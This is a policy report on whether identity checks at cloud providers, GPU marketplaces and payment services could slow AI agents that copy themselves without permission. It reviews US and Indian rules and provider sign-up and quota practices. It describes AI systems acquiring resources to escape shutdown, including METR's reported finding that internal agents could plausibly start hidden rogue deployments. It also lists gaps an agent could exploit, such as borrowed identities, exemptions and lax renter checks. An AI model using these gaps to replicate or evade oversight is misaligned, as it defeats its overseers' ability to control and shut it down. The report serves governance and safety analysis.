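# Identity checks on computing power and payments, and how far they would slow the spread of unsanctioned AI agents

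## What are these identity checks, and why might they slow AI agents?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business takes to establish who a customer is, before or while serving them. Banks run them because anti-money-laundering laws require it. Companies that rent out computing power ("compute") also run some of them, mostly to make sure they get paid. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed legally requiring these companies to check their very largest AI customers. In a footnote, they also raised the case of an AI program looking for machines on which to copy itself.

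An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can browse the web, run code and buy services to pursue a goal. It normally uses somebody else's account and money. An unsanctioned agent would run and acquire resources without the permission of its developer or any accountable operator. If sellers of compute and payment services deal only with customers they can identify, such an agent would have difficulty with each purchase. The difficulty depends on what it has to buy and how much the sellers actually find out about their customers.

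### What a copy needs

In an early test of self-copying, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks that involved acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. RepliBench, a later set of tests, divides self-copying into obtaining resources, gaining access to the model's files, deploying the copy and keeping it running, according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026). For questions of identity, it is more useful to list what a new copy needs: a model, a machine, an account and a way to pay.

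If the agent has the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, its copy can run anywhere with strong enough processors. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Without the weights, the copy has to send its requests to a company that hosts a model, so it needs an account there and has another bill to pay. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, describes two places for a check: compute providers can check who is renting, and AI companies can check who is using their models. An agent running on published weights doesn't need to use an AI company's service. One that relies on a hosted model does, but it can run on a cheap ordinary server because the heavy computing happens elsewhere.

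An agent with a human helper could buy a few graphics processors from a shop instead of renting them. But renting is quick and requires no physical work, so fast growth would probably depend on it.

An agent can pay its own way only if its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week by writing and publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs roughly a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous use. These are different systems and the margin is thin, but the idea of an agent funding itself is not absurd. Even a self-funding agent, however, still depends on a particular host or on what the paper calls an "identity-gated account", and whoever closes that account stops the agent,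 however much money it has.

An agent lacks the kind of identity such an account requires. People prove who they are with a body and with papers from the state, and an agent has neither, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and calls the barriers of ordinary finance "insurmountable" for agents, because they have no legal status and cannot obtain government identification. It offers an alternative, a pair of cryptographic keys, which anyone can generate without permission. "Insurmountable" is too strong, because an agent could use the identity of a willing partner, a paid stranger or a victim of identity theft. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes more mildly that the systems for deciding who may act and who is responsible assume a human or a predictable machine, and that nobody has rethought them for agents. This can help an agent, because a check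 designed to catch people lying about which human they are may not test whether there is a human at all.

A model's skill is a separate question from its legal status. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that models could start cloud machines, write self-spreading code and copy out their own weights where security was simple. It said they could not yet pass identity checks, set up lasting deployments or get past realistic security. That description is more than a year old, and training can close gaps in skill, but it cannot give a model legal identity documents such as a birth certificate.

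### From an email address to a company register

The weakest check is confirming an email address, which proves only that somebody can open the mailbox. An address is free, and the seller doesn't learn who uses it.

A code sent to a phone proves that somebody can read messages to that number at that moment. Each number costs a little, which deters people who want thousands of accounts. In countries where buyers of SIM cards must show identification, the phone company's files also link the number to a name, but the seller that sent the code does not see those files.

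When a cloud provider accepts a payment card, it relies on an identity check that a bank made earlier. US financial firms must have a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying a customer's identity, so the bank that issued the card will normally know whose card it is. The provider receives only an approval of the charge and perhaps confirmation that the billing address matches the one on file. It sees no identity document and cannot be sure that whoever entered the number is the cardholder. The bank does not know what the rented machine is doing. Investigators can combine the bank's and the provider's records afterwards, if they have a reason to ask for them.

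This works well enough for getting paid. Egan and Heim say that cloud companies may already run something similar to know-your-customer (KYC) checks on very large orders to make sure they get paid. But a billing department would see an agent that earns enough to pay its bills on time as a good customer.

Some purchases are made without a card, using an unhosted wallet, which is a crypto wallet whose keys only the user holds. As Qu and colleagues note, control of the money depends on the keys rather than on an account in a verified name, so the seller cannot rely on a bank's identity check. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents*, describes a system in which an agent pays a small fee each time it uses an online service, without a human signing up for a subscription or entering a card number. The fees are in USDC, a stablecoin (a crypto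 token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one US dollar). Some checks still apply, because Cloudflare, the internet security company behind the system, has opened the trial only to eligible buyers and sellers based in the US.

Requiring an identity document and a selfie is a much stronger check. Software, sometimes backed by a human reviewer, checks whether the document looks genuine and whether the face on it matches the one in a new photo or video. A pass is evidence that a real person of that name was in front of a camera when the account was opened, but not of who uses the account later.

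Business customers may also have to show that their company exists and who owns it. Egan and Heim, borrowing from banking, list what a compute provider might collect: proof of incorporation, the registered office, a tax number, the directors, and the beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the firm or owns at least 25 percent of it. For each one, the provider would want a date of birth, a home address and the number of a government identity document. In principle, this check gives a seller more information than any other. But a company can exist mainly to hide the people behind it. Egan and Heim note that such shell companies have made enforcement difficult for the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, and they expect some customers to keep hiding their identities even if disclosure rules tighten.

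None of these checks, from the mailbox to the company register, establishes who decides what the machine does, and this limit matters more for agents than for ordinary fraud. The better checks establish only that a person or company of a certain name exists and took part in opening the account. Someone can therefore open an account honestly, pass every check, and then hand the account to an agent.

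### Delays and ceilings

Suppose the checks do get in an agent's way. What that does to its spread depends on when the obstacle comes up.

A one-off delay holds the agent up only once. Finding a first seller willing to serve it might take weeks, and so might setting up a company. After that, the agent may be able to use the same account or company to get later machines. Its growth then starts later but is as fast as it would have been without the delay.

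A recurring delay happens each time the population of agents grows. Quotas, the limits that providers set on how many machines an account may run, can cause one. If a new account gets only a few machines, an agent that needs more has to request a higher limit or open another account, and may face the identity check again. Even a short delay slows growth considerably, because every generation of copies must wait before producing the next. The delay would have little effect on an agent that only keeps a single copy running.

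Identity checks may also limit how far an agent can spread. If every account needs a different real identity and the agent can get only a limited number, growth stops when they run out. The same happens if the only sellers who skip the checks have few machines to rent.

Checks can also lower the ceiling by making copies easier to remove. In Qu and colleagues' account, a family of copies lasts only while new ones come online faster than anyone takes the old ones down. An identity check slows the arrivals and can also speed up the removals. If 50 machines trace back to one verified customer, a provider that catches one of them can close all 50, so a check may be worth having even when the agent gets through it.

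Qu and colleagues are sceptical about control of this sort. Copies can spread across providers and countries and pay from wallets that no bank controls, so in their view centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". They base this on how the technology works and do not measure how much rarer the agents would become. It is odd to dismiss an effect on prevalence, since that is most of what identity checks could hope to achieve, and ten copies are a very different problem from ten million. They answer that rare things can still matter, citing early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked marginal at first but had lasting effects. A limit on the number of agents will give little comfort to someone who thinks a handful could do grave harm, but it should matter a great deal to someone who worries about a population too large to shut down.

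### Where the idea came from

Plans to identify cloud customers predate concerns about AI agents. A 2021 US executive order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify who opens accounts with them, to counter malicious hacking. In 2023 Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, 2023) supported them for very large amounts of compute used in AI development.

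Egan and Heim developed the idea into a detailed scheme later that year. They were chiefly concerned with who trains the most powerful models, and with Chinese military access to American chips through the cloud. As a starting threshold, they suggested the amount of compute used to train models like GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. They left out the compute that people use to run finished models. They mention agents only in a footnote, where they imagine a model behaving like a computer worm and seeking more compute, perhaps to replicate, and call for measures to ensure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. A few rented machines running copies of such a model would fall far below the threshold, so the scheme as proposed would have missed the agent described in the footnote. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, later argued that compute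 providers should have legal obligations connected with the deployment of AI as well as its development, which comes closer to covering a running agent.

The other line of work is about what agents can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR thought it very unlikely that agents developed over the following six months would be able to do this, unless the trend broke. It argued that an agent trying to escape the notice of police and fraud-prevention teams would have to carry out complex operations reliably, while the agents of the time could solve hour-long coding problems but still made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. This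 reasoning implies that unreliable agents could not evade fraud teams, but it does not show that identity checks would stop a competent agent.

That forecast, and the reassurance METR drew from it in 2025, covered only six months, which have now passed. METR based the forecast on the time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's aggressive projection for April 2026 was about 13 and a half hours, and it considered even 20 hours too little for rogue replication. By June 2026, METR (2026) was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR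 does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. If the lower figure is right, METR's projection held up.

METR has also looked at agents that would not need to rent machines. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running on its own without any person knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. These agents could run on the company's own machines, where no seller would check their identity. They would face identity checks only if they tried to move to machines rented from someone else.

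## What does the law require cloud providers to know about their customers?

The United States has been working since 2021 on a law requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, but does not appear to have one in force. India has had one since 2022, and it covers every customer, foreign or not. Much of the recent American effort has gone into the narrower question of whether Chinese companies are renting chips they are barred from buying. A rule about that took effect in November 2026, but it does not create a duty to identify customers, though it is easily mistaken for one.

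### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the 2021 order on cloud accounts, on 19 January, the day before he left office. *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) explained that the order called for identification and record-keeping by American providers of "infrastructure as a service" that deal with foreigners. These providers rent out basic computing resources, such as processors and storage, on which customers run software of their choice. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, doing their damage and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, and called for reports on foreigners who train large AI models that could help with hacking.

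The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, drafted a rule to carry out both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In an earlier consultation, commenters had reported that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they usually asked for an email address and a payment method. The draft would have required providers to collect a name, a street address, an email address, a telephone number and the means and source of payment, including the card number or crypto wallet address. They would also have had to log the network address, date and time of each visit to the account. Companies opening accounts would have had to name their beneficial owners. Providers would have had to keep all these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

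Since a wallet address counts as payment information, the draft would have let customers keep paying in crypto, though the provider would have had to identify them some other way.

For foreign customers, the provider would also have had to verify the identity before opening the account. It would have needed a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and could have used documents, other methods, or both to reach it. One provider might have complied by asking for a passport and a selfie, and another by checking a name and address against a database. The bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them was unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It also asked whether to refer to the federal guidelines on digital identity, which would have made "reasonable belief" more specific.

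The draft had no minimum size, so unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it would have reached an agent renting a single cheap server. It covered free trials, whole machines and virtual private servers, which are slices of a shared machine and can cost a few dollars a month. It would probably not have reached a company that only hosts a model, because that company's customers send requests to software the company chose. But an agent relying on a hosted model would still have had to rent a server.

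### How an agent would have fared under the draft

The draft rule defined a customer as an individual or an entity, and an entity as a corporation, partnership or other organisation. An AI agent acting for itself is neither, so if it had applied for a server honestly, its application should have failed. A dishonest application might have succeeded, depending on how closely the provider checked it.

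The biggest gap was that the identification rules stopped applying to an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were "US persons", a category that includes anyone located in the country. Providers had to use "reasonable due diligence" on people who claimed to be American, but the bureau still asked for comments on whether the required data would let providers tell Americans from foreigners. The exemption made sense in a rule about foreign hackers, but it makes much less sense for agents, because an agent has no nationality and the strictness of the check would have depended on the one it claimed.

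The draft would also have let each provider set its own terms for customers whose identity was still uncertain, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The bureau had not decided whether to let people use an account before they passed the check, and asked for comments on that too. If providers had allowed it, the check would have slowed a new copy of an agent much less than refusing access outright, because the copy could have started work during the wait.

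Under the draft, providers would have reported to the department how many foreign accounts remained unverified and what they were doing to stop people who had failed a check from opening new accounts. This could have made a failed check a lasting obstacle at that provider. But the draft limited the sharing of identity records with outsiders, with an exception for threat information, so an agent refused by one company could often have gone to another that didn't know about the refusal.

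A provider could also have avoided the identification duty by running an approved programme against abuse. Staff or software would have watched for "red flags", such as suspicious identity evidence or unusual account activity, and the department would have considered whether the provider cooperated with police and shared data with other providers. It is unclear whether this would have caught agents better than identity checks. Monitoring behaviour can reveal an agent whose human helper passed every identity check. But the draft defined red flags as signs of malicious cyber activity, meaning attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them, so an agent that only wrote blog posts and paid its bills would not have raised any.

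The draft's AI provisions would not have closed that gap. They would have required reports when a foreigner used an American provider to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking, but an agent that copies and runs an existing model does no training.

### Objections, and what became of the draft

Civil liberties groups objected to the amount of data involved. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that the rule would send customers' information to the Commerce Department without the subpoena, court order or warrant that the Stored Communications Act requires. It also warned that the stores of sensitive information would make cloud providers attractive targets for attackers. A breach could undermine the rule's aim of stopping impostors by giving them the identity data they need.

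Others doubted that the rule would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's aim, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) called the proposed solutions deficient enough to be ineffective. Some commenters in the earlier consultation had argued that malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity verification. This is probably true of a foreign intelligence service but less obviously true of every AI agent, and a check that stops only the less capable agents would still reduce their number.

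The draft is not binding, and its present status is unclear. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the bureau expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule, but it seems to have neither issued one nor formally withdrawn the draft. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's order on AI has since been revoked. That order was the basis for the draft's provisions on resellers and AI training. The duty to identify foreign customers rests on the 2021 order, which Trump signed, so the administration could conceivably revive it.

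### Licences for renting chips

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but for years they mostly did not cover renting them. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how a data centre in Southeast Asia or the Middle East could rent American chips over the internet to Chinese companies, even though shipping the same chips to those companies would have required a licence. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would raise its total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60 percent.

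The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after a committee vote of 51 to 0. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which prints the bill and the debate, the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's access to controlled American technology over a network if its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said a Chinese firm might then need a licence to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. He also listed training AI systems that evade human oversight as a use worth controlling. This was about the closest the debate came to unsanctioned agents, and it concerned foreigners training such systems rather than the systems renting machines for themselves.

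The Senate's version, S. 3519, is narrower. It covers only access through infrastructure as a service by the governments, companies and residents of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. IAPS wants it to cover managed platforms too, because a company can train a model on one without renting the machines themselves.

On 30 July 2026, the bill was still waiting for a Senate vote, and Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill. wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* lists no step for S. 3519 after its referral to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025. CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* lists none for the House bill after it reached the Senate on 13 January. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and it is uncertain whether the current bill has moved since the summer.

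Meanwhile the Commerce Department used its existing powers to issue an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which came into force on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country on a restricted list. Data centres that already provided such compute have 90 days to get a licence.

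"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power that the export rules use. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s.

### Why a licensing rule is different from an identity check

The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. A data centre has to learn only enough to tell whether a customer belongs to a restricted group, and can serve everyone outside that group without learning more. For a large Chinese customer, this may involve much the same checks as a know-your-customer rule, but a know-your-customer rule would require the provider to identify every customer before giving them access to a machine.

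An agent could rent eight H100s through an account in the name of a small Canadian company, and the data centre would need no licence to serve it, because eight chips are about one percent of the threshold and the company is not Chinese. The rule doesn't cover ordinary servers without advanced AI chips at all. The Remote Access Security Act would not change this by itself, because it lets the department write rules but doesn't specify what they would be. The department could in theory use that power to require identification from many more foreign customers, but the bill's sponsors have shown no sign of wanting that, and American customers would still not be covered.

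The November rule may still improve record-keeping a little. The threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's restricted customers together, and to treat linked sites as one. An operator that wants to stay below it therefore has a reason to ask even small business customers where they are headquartered. It may never ask people who rent a machine as individuals.

One American export rule does mention know-your-customer checks by name. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions in the Federal Register for exporting certain AI chips to China. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. American law therefore requires such checks more explicitly of a Chinese buyer of American chips than of an American cloud provider. These checks, too, are meant to keep out forbidden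 parties, such as those already under export restrictions, and an unknown AI agent would not be on any list of them.

Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Those reports could include only what providers happen to know.

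For agents that rely on a hosted model, restrictions on the model might matter more than restrictions on chips. IAPS describes a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic then shut off access. IAPS is unsure whether current law lets the Commerce Department restrict remote use of a model, but the House version of the Remote Access Security Act seems broad enough to allow it. A company that must keep foreign nationals from using a model has to find out the nationality of every user, including Americans, which is much closer to a universal identity check than anything in the chip rules.

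### India's rule for every customer

India went further than any of this. On 28 April 2022 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government agency that handles cyber incidents, issued its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). They apply to data centres, cloud providers, sellers of virtual private servers, and virtual private network (VPN) services, which route a customer's internet traffic through their own machines. CERT-In said it issued them because, when investigating incidents, it had often found that providers didn't have the information it needed or couldn't readily supply it.

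Each provider must record:

- the customer's validated name
- a validated address and validated contact numbers
- the dates of hire
- the network addresses that the customer was given or uses
- the email address, network address and time of registration
- the purpose of hiring the service
- the ownership pattern of the customer

The provider must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two in the American draft. The directions cover Indian citizens as well as foreigners, and purchases of any size. They were due to take effect after 60 days, in late June 2022, but CERT-In extended the deadline to 25 September for small businesses and for providers that had to set up ways of validating customers' details.

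The directions don't define "validated", so how much they hinder an agent depends on how each provider checks a customer's name. An annex lists acceptable identity papers, including a passport, a driving licence and proof of an Aadhaar number (India's national identity number), but it accompanies a separate clause on crypto exchanges and wallet companies. A cloud provider can ask for the same papers, which would be a serious obstacle for an agent. It can also do a lighter check and argue that it has validated the name, which would not be much of an obstacle.

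The directions require the purpose of hire, which the American draft did not include among its required data. The information must be accurate, but the directions require validation only of names, addresses and contact numbers, and a language model can easily write a plausible business purpose. The stated purpose might help later, if investigators find a server doing something quite different from what the customer declared.

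The Indian rule is probably most useful for that kind of tracing. CERT-In can order a provider to hand over information, in near real time if necessary, for incident response or preventive work. Providers must also keep their system logs for 180 days. If CERT-In found a copy of an AI agent on an Indian server, it could ask who had rented the machine and look for other machines under the same name, telephone number or owner. A provider that refuses CERT-In's demands can be punished under the Information Technology Act.

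However, the directions do not require providers to check customers' information again later, whereas the American draft would have required periodic re-verification. They also cover only the Indian market, so an agent that wanted to avoid these checks could apply to a provider elsewhere.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Who must be identified | Must identity be verified? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
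| United States: Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American cloud providers and of their foreign resellers, with beneficial owners | Yes, by a method the provider chooses; customers established to be US persons are exempt | No; no final rule or withdrawal known |
| United States: Remote Access Security Act | Nobody directly; the Commerce Department could restrict or license foreign access | Not in the bill itself | No; awaiting a Senate vote in July 2026, with no later action known |
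| United States: interim final rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Customers of data centres with advanced chips, to the extent needed to find companies with headquarters or parents in restricted countries | Due diligence on ownership and control, with no general check of personal identity | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| India: CERT-In directions, April 2022 | Every customer of data centres, cloud providers, virtual private servers and VPN services | Yes for names, addresses and contact numbers, by an unspecified method | Yes, since 2022 |

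## What do clouds, GPU marketplaces and decentralised networks ask of a renter?

Outside India, no law requires large cloud providers to identify every customer, so they mostly ask for what they need to get paid. A new customer can often start the same day with an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and no identity document. But new accounts come with small quotas, and at AWS and Google the quota for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, can be zero. For an agent that runs its own model, the quota may well be a bigger obstacle than signing up.

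Smaller sellers' checks vary more. Some GPU marketplaces check suppliers of machines more closely than they check renters. Decentralised networks may require only a crypto wallet from a renter, but the best-documented one has very little hardware.

### Opening an account at AWS

A new customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, first gives an email address and an account name. AWS emails a code to confirm that the customer can read messages at that address. The customer then sets a password, chooses a personal or business account, enters a full name, address and phone number, and accepts the customer agreement. Both kinds of account have the same features, and the standard steps for opening a business account don't include showing company documents.

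At this point the account exists, but the customer can't use any services. Activation requires a valid payment method, and AWS also has the customer verify the billing address. Next, the customer enters a phone number, solves a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated sign-ups), and types a code sent by text message or automated call. Finally, the customer chooses a support plan. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

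AWS lists the phone code under "identity verification", but none of the standard steps requires customers to prove that the name they typed is theirs. The CAPTCHA is the only step designed specifically to stop software, and it is probably weak now that models can read images well.

AWS evidently examines some applications more closely, since it advises anyone whose activation is delayed to look for emails asking for additional information. An applicant with a working phone and card who doesn't arouse suspicion would wait a day at most.

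### The same company in India

AWS runs a much stricter check on customers whose contact or billing address is in India. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, it validates their identity before giving them access to any service, to comply with the CERT-In directions. Individuals can use a tax card, voter card or driving licence, and businesses can use a tax card or certificate of incorporation. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name on the account exactly matches the name on the document.

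The customer also states the account's main purpose and its type of owner, and a company must name a director or another person in charge of operations. The card check is stricter too, as AWS charges two rupees, which it later refunds, and may send the customer to the bank's site for confirmation. These steps are in addition to the usual email and phone codes. Customers who later change the name or document they used must pass the identity check again.

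CERT-In's directions do not say what counts as a "validated" name, and AWS has taken it to mean a name that matches a real document number. This check would stop an agent with an invented identity. It is less useful against borrowed or stolen documents, because AWS does not describe comparing the customer's face with the document.

E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, does compare faces. It asks foreign customers for a photo ID and a matching selfie, unless they have an Aadhaar number. Indian individuals can use either Aadhaar with a one-time code or a document with a selfie. Both companies are under the same directions, but an agent posing as a foreign customer would face a selfie check at E2E and only the ordinary sign-up at the other company.

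In India, AWS already checks documents before letting customers in, and individuals can still open accounts. This weakens the argument that a large cloud provider couldn't do such checks. Extending them to other countries would take some work, because not every country has central registers like India's, which can be used to confirm tax, voter, driving licence and company numbers. But the main reason AWS doesn't ask for the same documents elsewhere seems to be that nobody requires it to.

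### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has requirements much like AWS's. According to Microsoft's *Build in the cloud with an Azure account*, a customer needs a phone number, a credit or debit card that isn't prepaid, and an account with either Microsoft or GitHub, the code-sharing site it owns. Microsoft may place a temporary one-dollar hold on the card. It says it uses the phone number and card to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots".

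Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* rules out internet telephone numbers, along with virtual and prepaid cards. These are the easiest to get in bulk or without much identification. Refusing them pushes customers towards phone companies and banks, which may have done their own checks. But if a person lends an agent a phone and a card, Microsoft's two checks will give the same results as they would for that person.

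Google asks for more when it can't verify a customer's payment details. It suspends the account and requests an image of the card or a bank statement, according to its *Verify payment information to continue*. It tells customers to cover all but the last four digits of the number and leave their name visible. Google also warns that trying to open more accounts in the meantime may cause delay, so it apparently looks for people who respond to a suspension by opening another account.

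Google may also email a customer to ask for identity information or documents. Google Cloud's *Verify your identity* says the review can take a few days. The customer can still buy and deploy products from Google's cloud marketplace for 30 days after the email. A new copy of an agent could do a lot in that time, though it would have to leave or obtain acceptable identity documents before the 30 days ended.

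Google deletes the card images and bank statements after 90 days, which protects privacy and reduces what a thief could steal. But investigators who find an agent six months later would not have the document that got its account reopened, although Google presumably keeps the ordinary billing records for longer.

Checking mainly customers who look suspicious makes sense if the aim is to stop payment fraud. Stolen cards produce mismatched addresses and disputed charges, which give the provider a reason to ask for identity documents. An agent that used a willing person's card and paid its bills would produce neither, so it probably wouldn't be caught at sign-up, though it might be caught later for what it does with the machine.

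### Quotas on new accounts

Providers still limit what customers can rent after sign-up. They set these quotas partly to protect customers from surprise bills and partly to keep sudden surges in demand from using up machines that other customers need. The quotas also affect AI agents, although neither aim concerns them.

AWS sets its quotas in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), its units of processor capacity. In its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS gives a new account a default quota of five vCPUs per region for ordinary machines and zero for machines with GPUs or other AI chips, according to *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. The defaults may differ in other AWS regions.

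Five vCPUs are enough for one or two small servers. An agent that sends its requests to a hosted model needs no more than that, so this quota would hardly delay its first copy. An agent that runs on its own weights can't start until AWS raises the GPU quota. The limits therefore hinder the second kind of agent more, which is also the kind that no AI company can switch off.

A customer requests a higher quota separately for each region and can describe what the machines are for. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* gives the examples of a small GPU machine, which uses four vCPUs, and a large one with Nvidia's B200 chips, which uses 192. So a customer starting from zero needs an increase even for the smallest GPU machine, and a much larger increase for one that can hold a big model.

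AWS approves small quota increases automatically and passes larger requests to its support staff, who can approve, refuse or partly grant them, according to the AWS documentation quoted in Classmethod's *Service Quotas の申請後、処理 ~ 完了するまでの期間を教えてください* (2024). An increase may take several days to come into effect. AWS may also ask about the intended use and turn down a request if the answer is unclear, according to a reply on its question-and-answer site, *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*.

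Some new accounts start even lower than the published default. In *New AWS India account*, a user complains that their quota is one vCPU, when the small free-tier machine they wanted needs two. Their request for more was still pending. Because the account was Indian, the user had presumably passed the document check, but they still couldn't start a server.

According to Google Cloud, a customer needs two GPU quotas, one for the particular GPU model in the particular region and a global one covering all GPUs. Requests for more quota are subject to review. On its form for requesting additional billing quota, Google says it typically replies in about two business days. At least one customer asking for more capacity was told to expect three to five.

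Customers' complaints suggest that the wait can be longer, or that the request can be refused. One user wanted a single GPU for a small Korean speech synthesis project and estimated the cost at $35 to $140 a month. *Unable to increase GPU quota* reports that Google's form limited this user to a new value "between 0 and 0". Another user had upgraded to a paid account in January 2026, and *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026) reports that the GPU quota was still zero more than two days later. These complaints show that an honest customer with a working card can get stuck at the quota stage, but not how often this happens, because people whose requests go through quickly don't post about it.

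Later quota increases are easier to get than the first. AWS raises quotas automatically as a customer uses more, and Google may do the same. Google also has an optional tool that tries to raise a quota when an account nears its limit, typically by around 10 to 20 percent. At that rate, doubling a quota takes four to eight increases. Because the increases are proportional, the tool doesn't help an account with a GPU quota of zero.

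A quota therefore causes recurring delays, which get shorter as an account builds up a good record. Copies of an agent that share one well-established account face shorter delays, but they are also the easiest to remove together. Copies with separate accounts each have to build up a record of their own.

Other providers cap the number of machines a customer can rent or how much they can cost. Vultr, a smaller cloud company, caps both. A customer who wants more must confirm their profile, state the size of their organisation, describe the use and type their name as a signature. These are still the customer's own statements, but they leave a record that a reviewer can compare with the account's activity.

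Fireworks, which hosts AI models for other companies, is less cautious than Google, where a customer can fail to get permission to use even one modest GPU. Once a customer has a payment method on file, Fireworks raises their quota for training jobs from zero to 32 GPUs of each of three advanced types, or 96 in all. The customer still has to pay for the time in advance, and training a model on Fireworks' platform is different from renting a whole machine.

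### Who gets checked at a GPU marketplace

A GPU marketplace is a platform where owners, called hosts, rent out their graphics processors. Hosts range from hobbyists with one machine at home to companies with data centres. The platform finds the customers and collects the money.

Hosts have to identify themselves. Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* tells new hosts to verify their identity and accept a hosting agreement before they install the software and list machines. Runpod rents out GPUs from data centres and from a smaller pool of individual owners. It requires KYC verification from every host in the smaller pool, and larger hosts there must also sign contracts about the service they provide. According to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, the company no longer accepts new individual hosts.

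Renters often have less to prove. Where checks are lightest, a marketplace may let someone rent a machine after confirming an email address and paying a few dollars into an account. TensorDock's *Terms of Service* reserve the right to verify a renter's payment information before confirming an order, and to decide which customers to serve. This lets the company turn people down but doesn't commit it to checking anyone's identity.

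The difference makes commercial sense. A host receives money from the platform and has strangers' data and programs on its machines, so a dishonest host could cheat both the platform and its customers. A renter who pays in advance can't run up an unpaid bill, because the platform stops the machine when the money runs out.

According to Runpod's *Billing overview*, a renter buys credits, needs at least an hour's worth to start a machine, and loses the use of it when the balance reaches zero. The payment company Stripe processes card payments. Customers who want to pay in crypto must complete "any required KYC verification" before their first payment. The identity check therefore depends partly on how the renter pays, and the wording suggests that some crypto customers may face no check.

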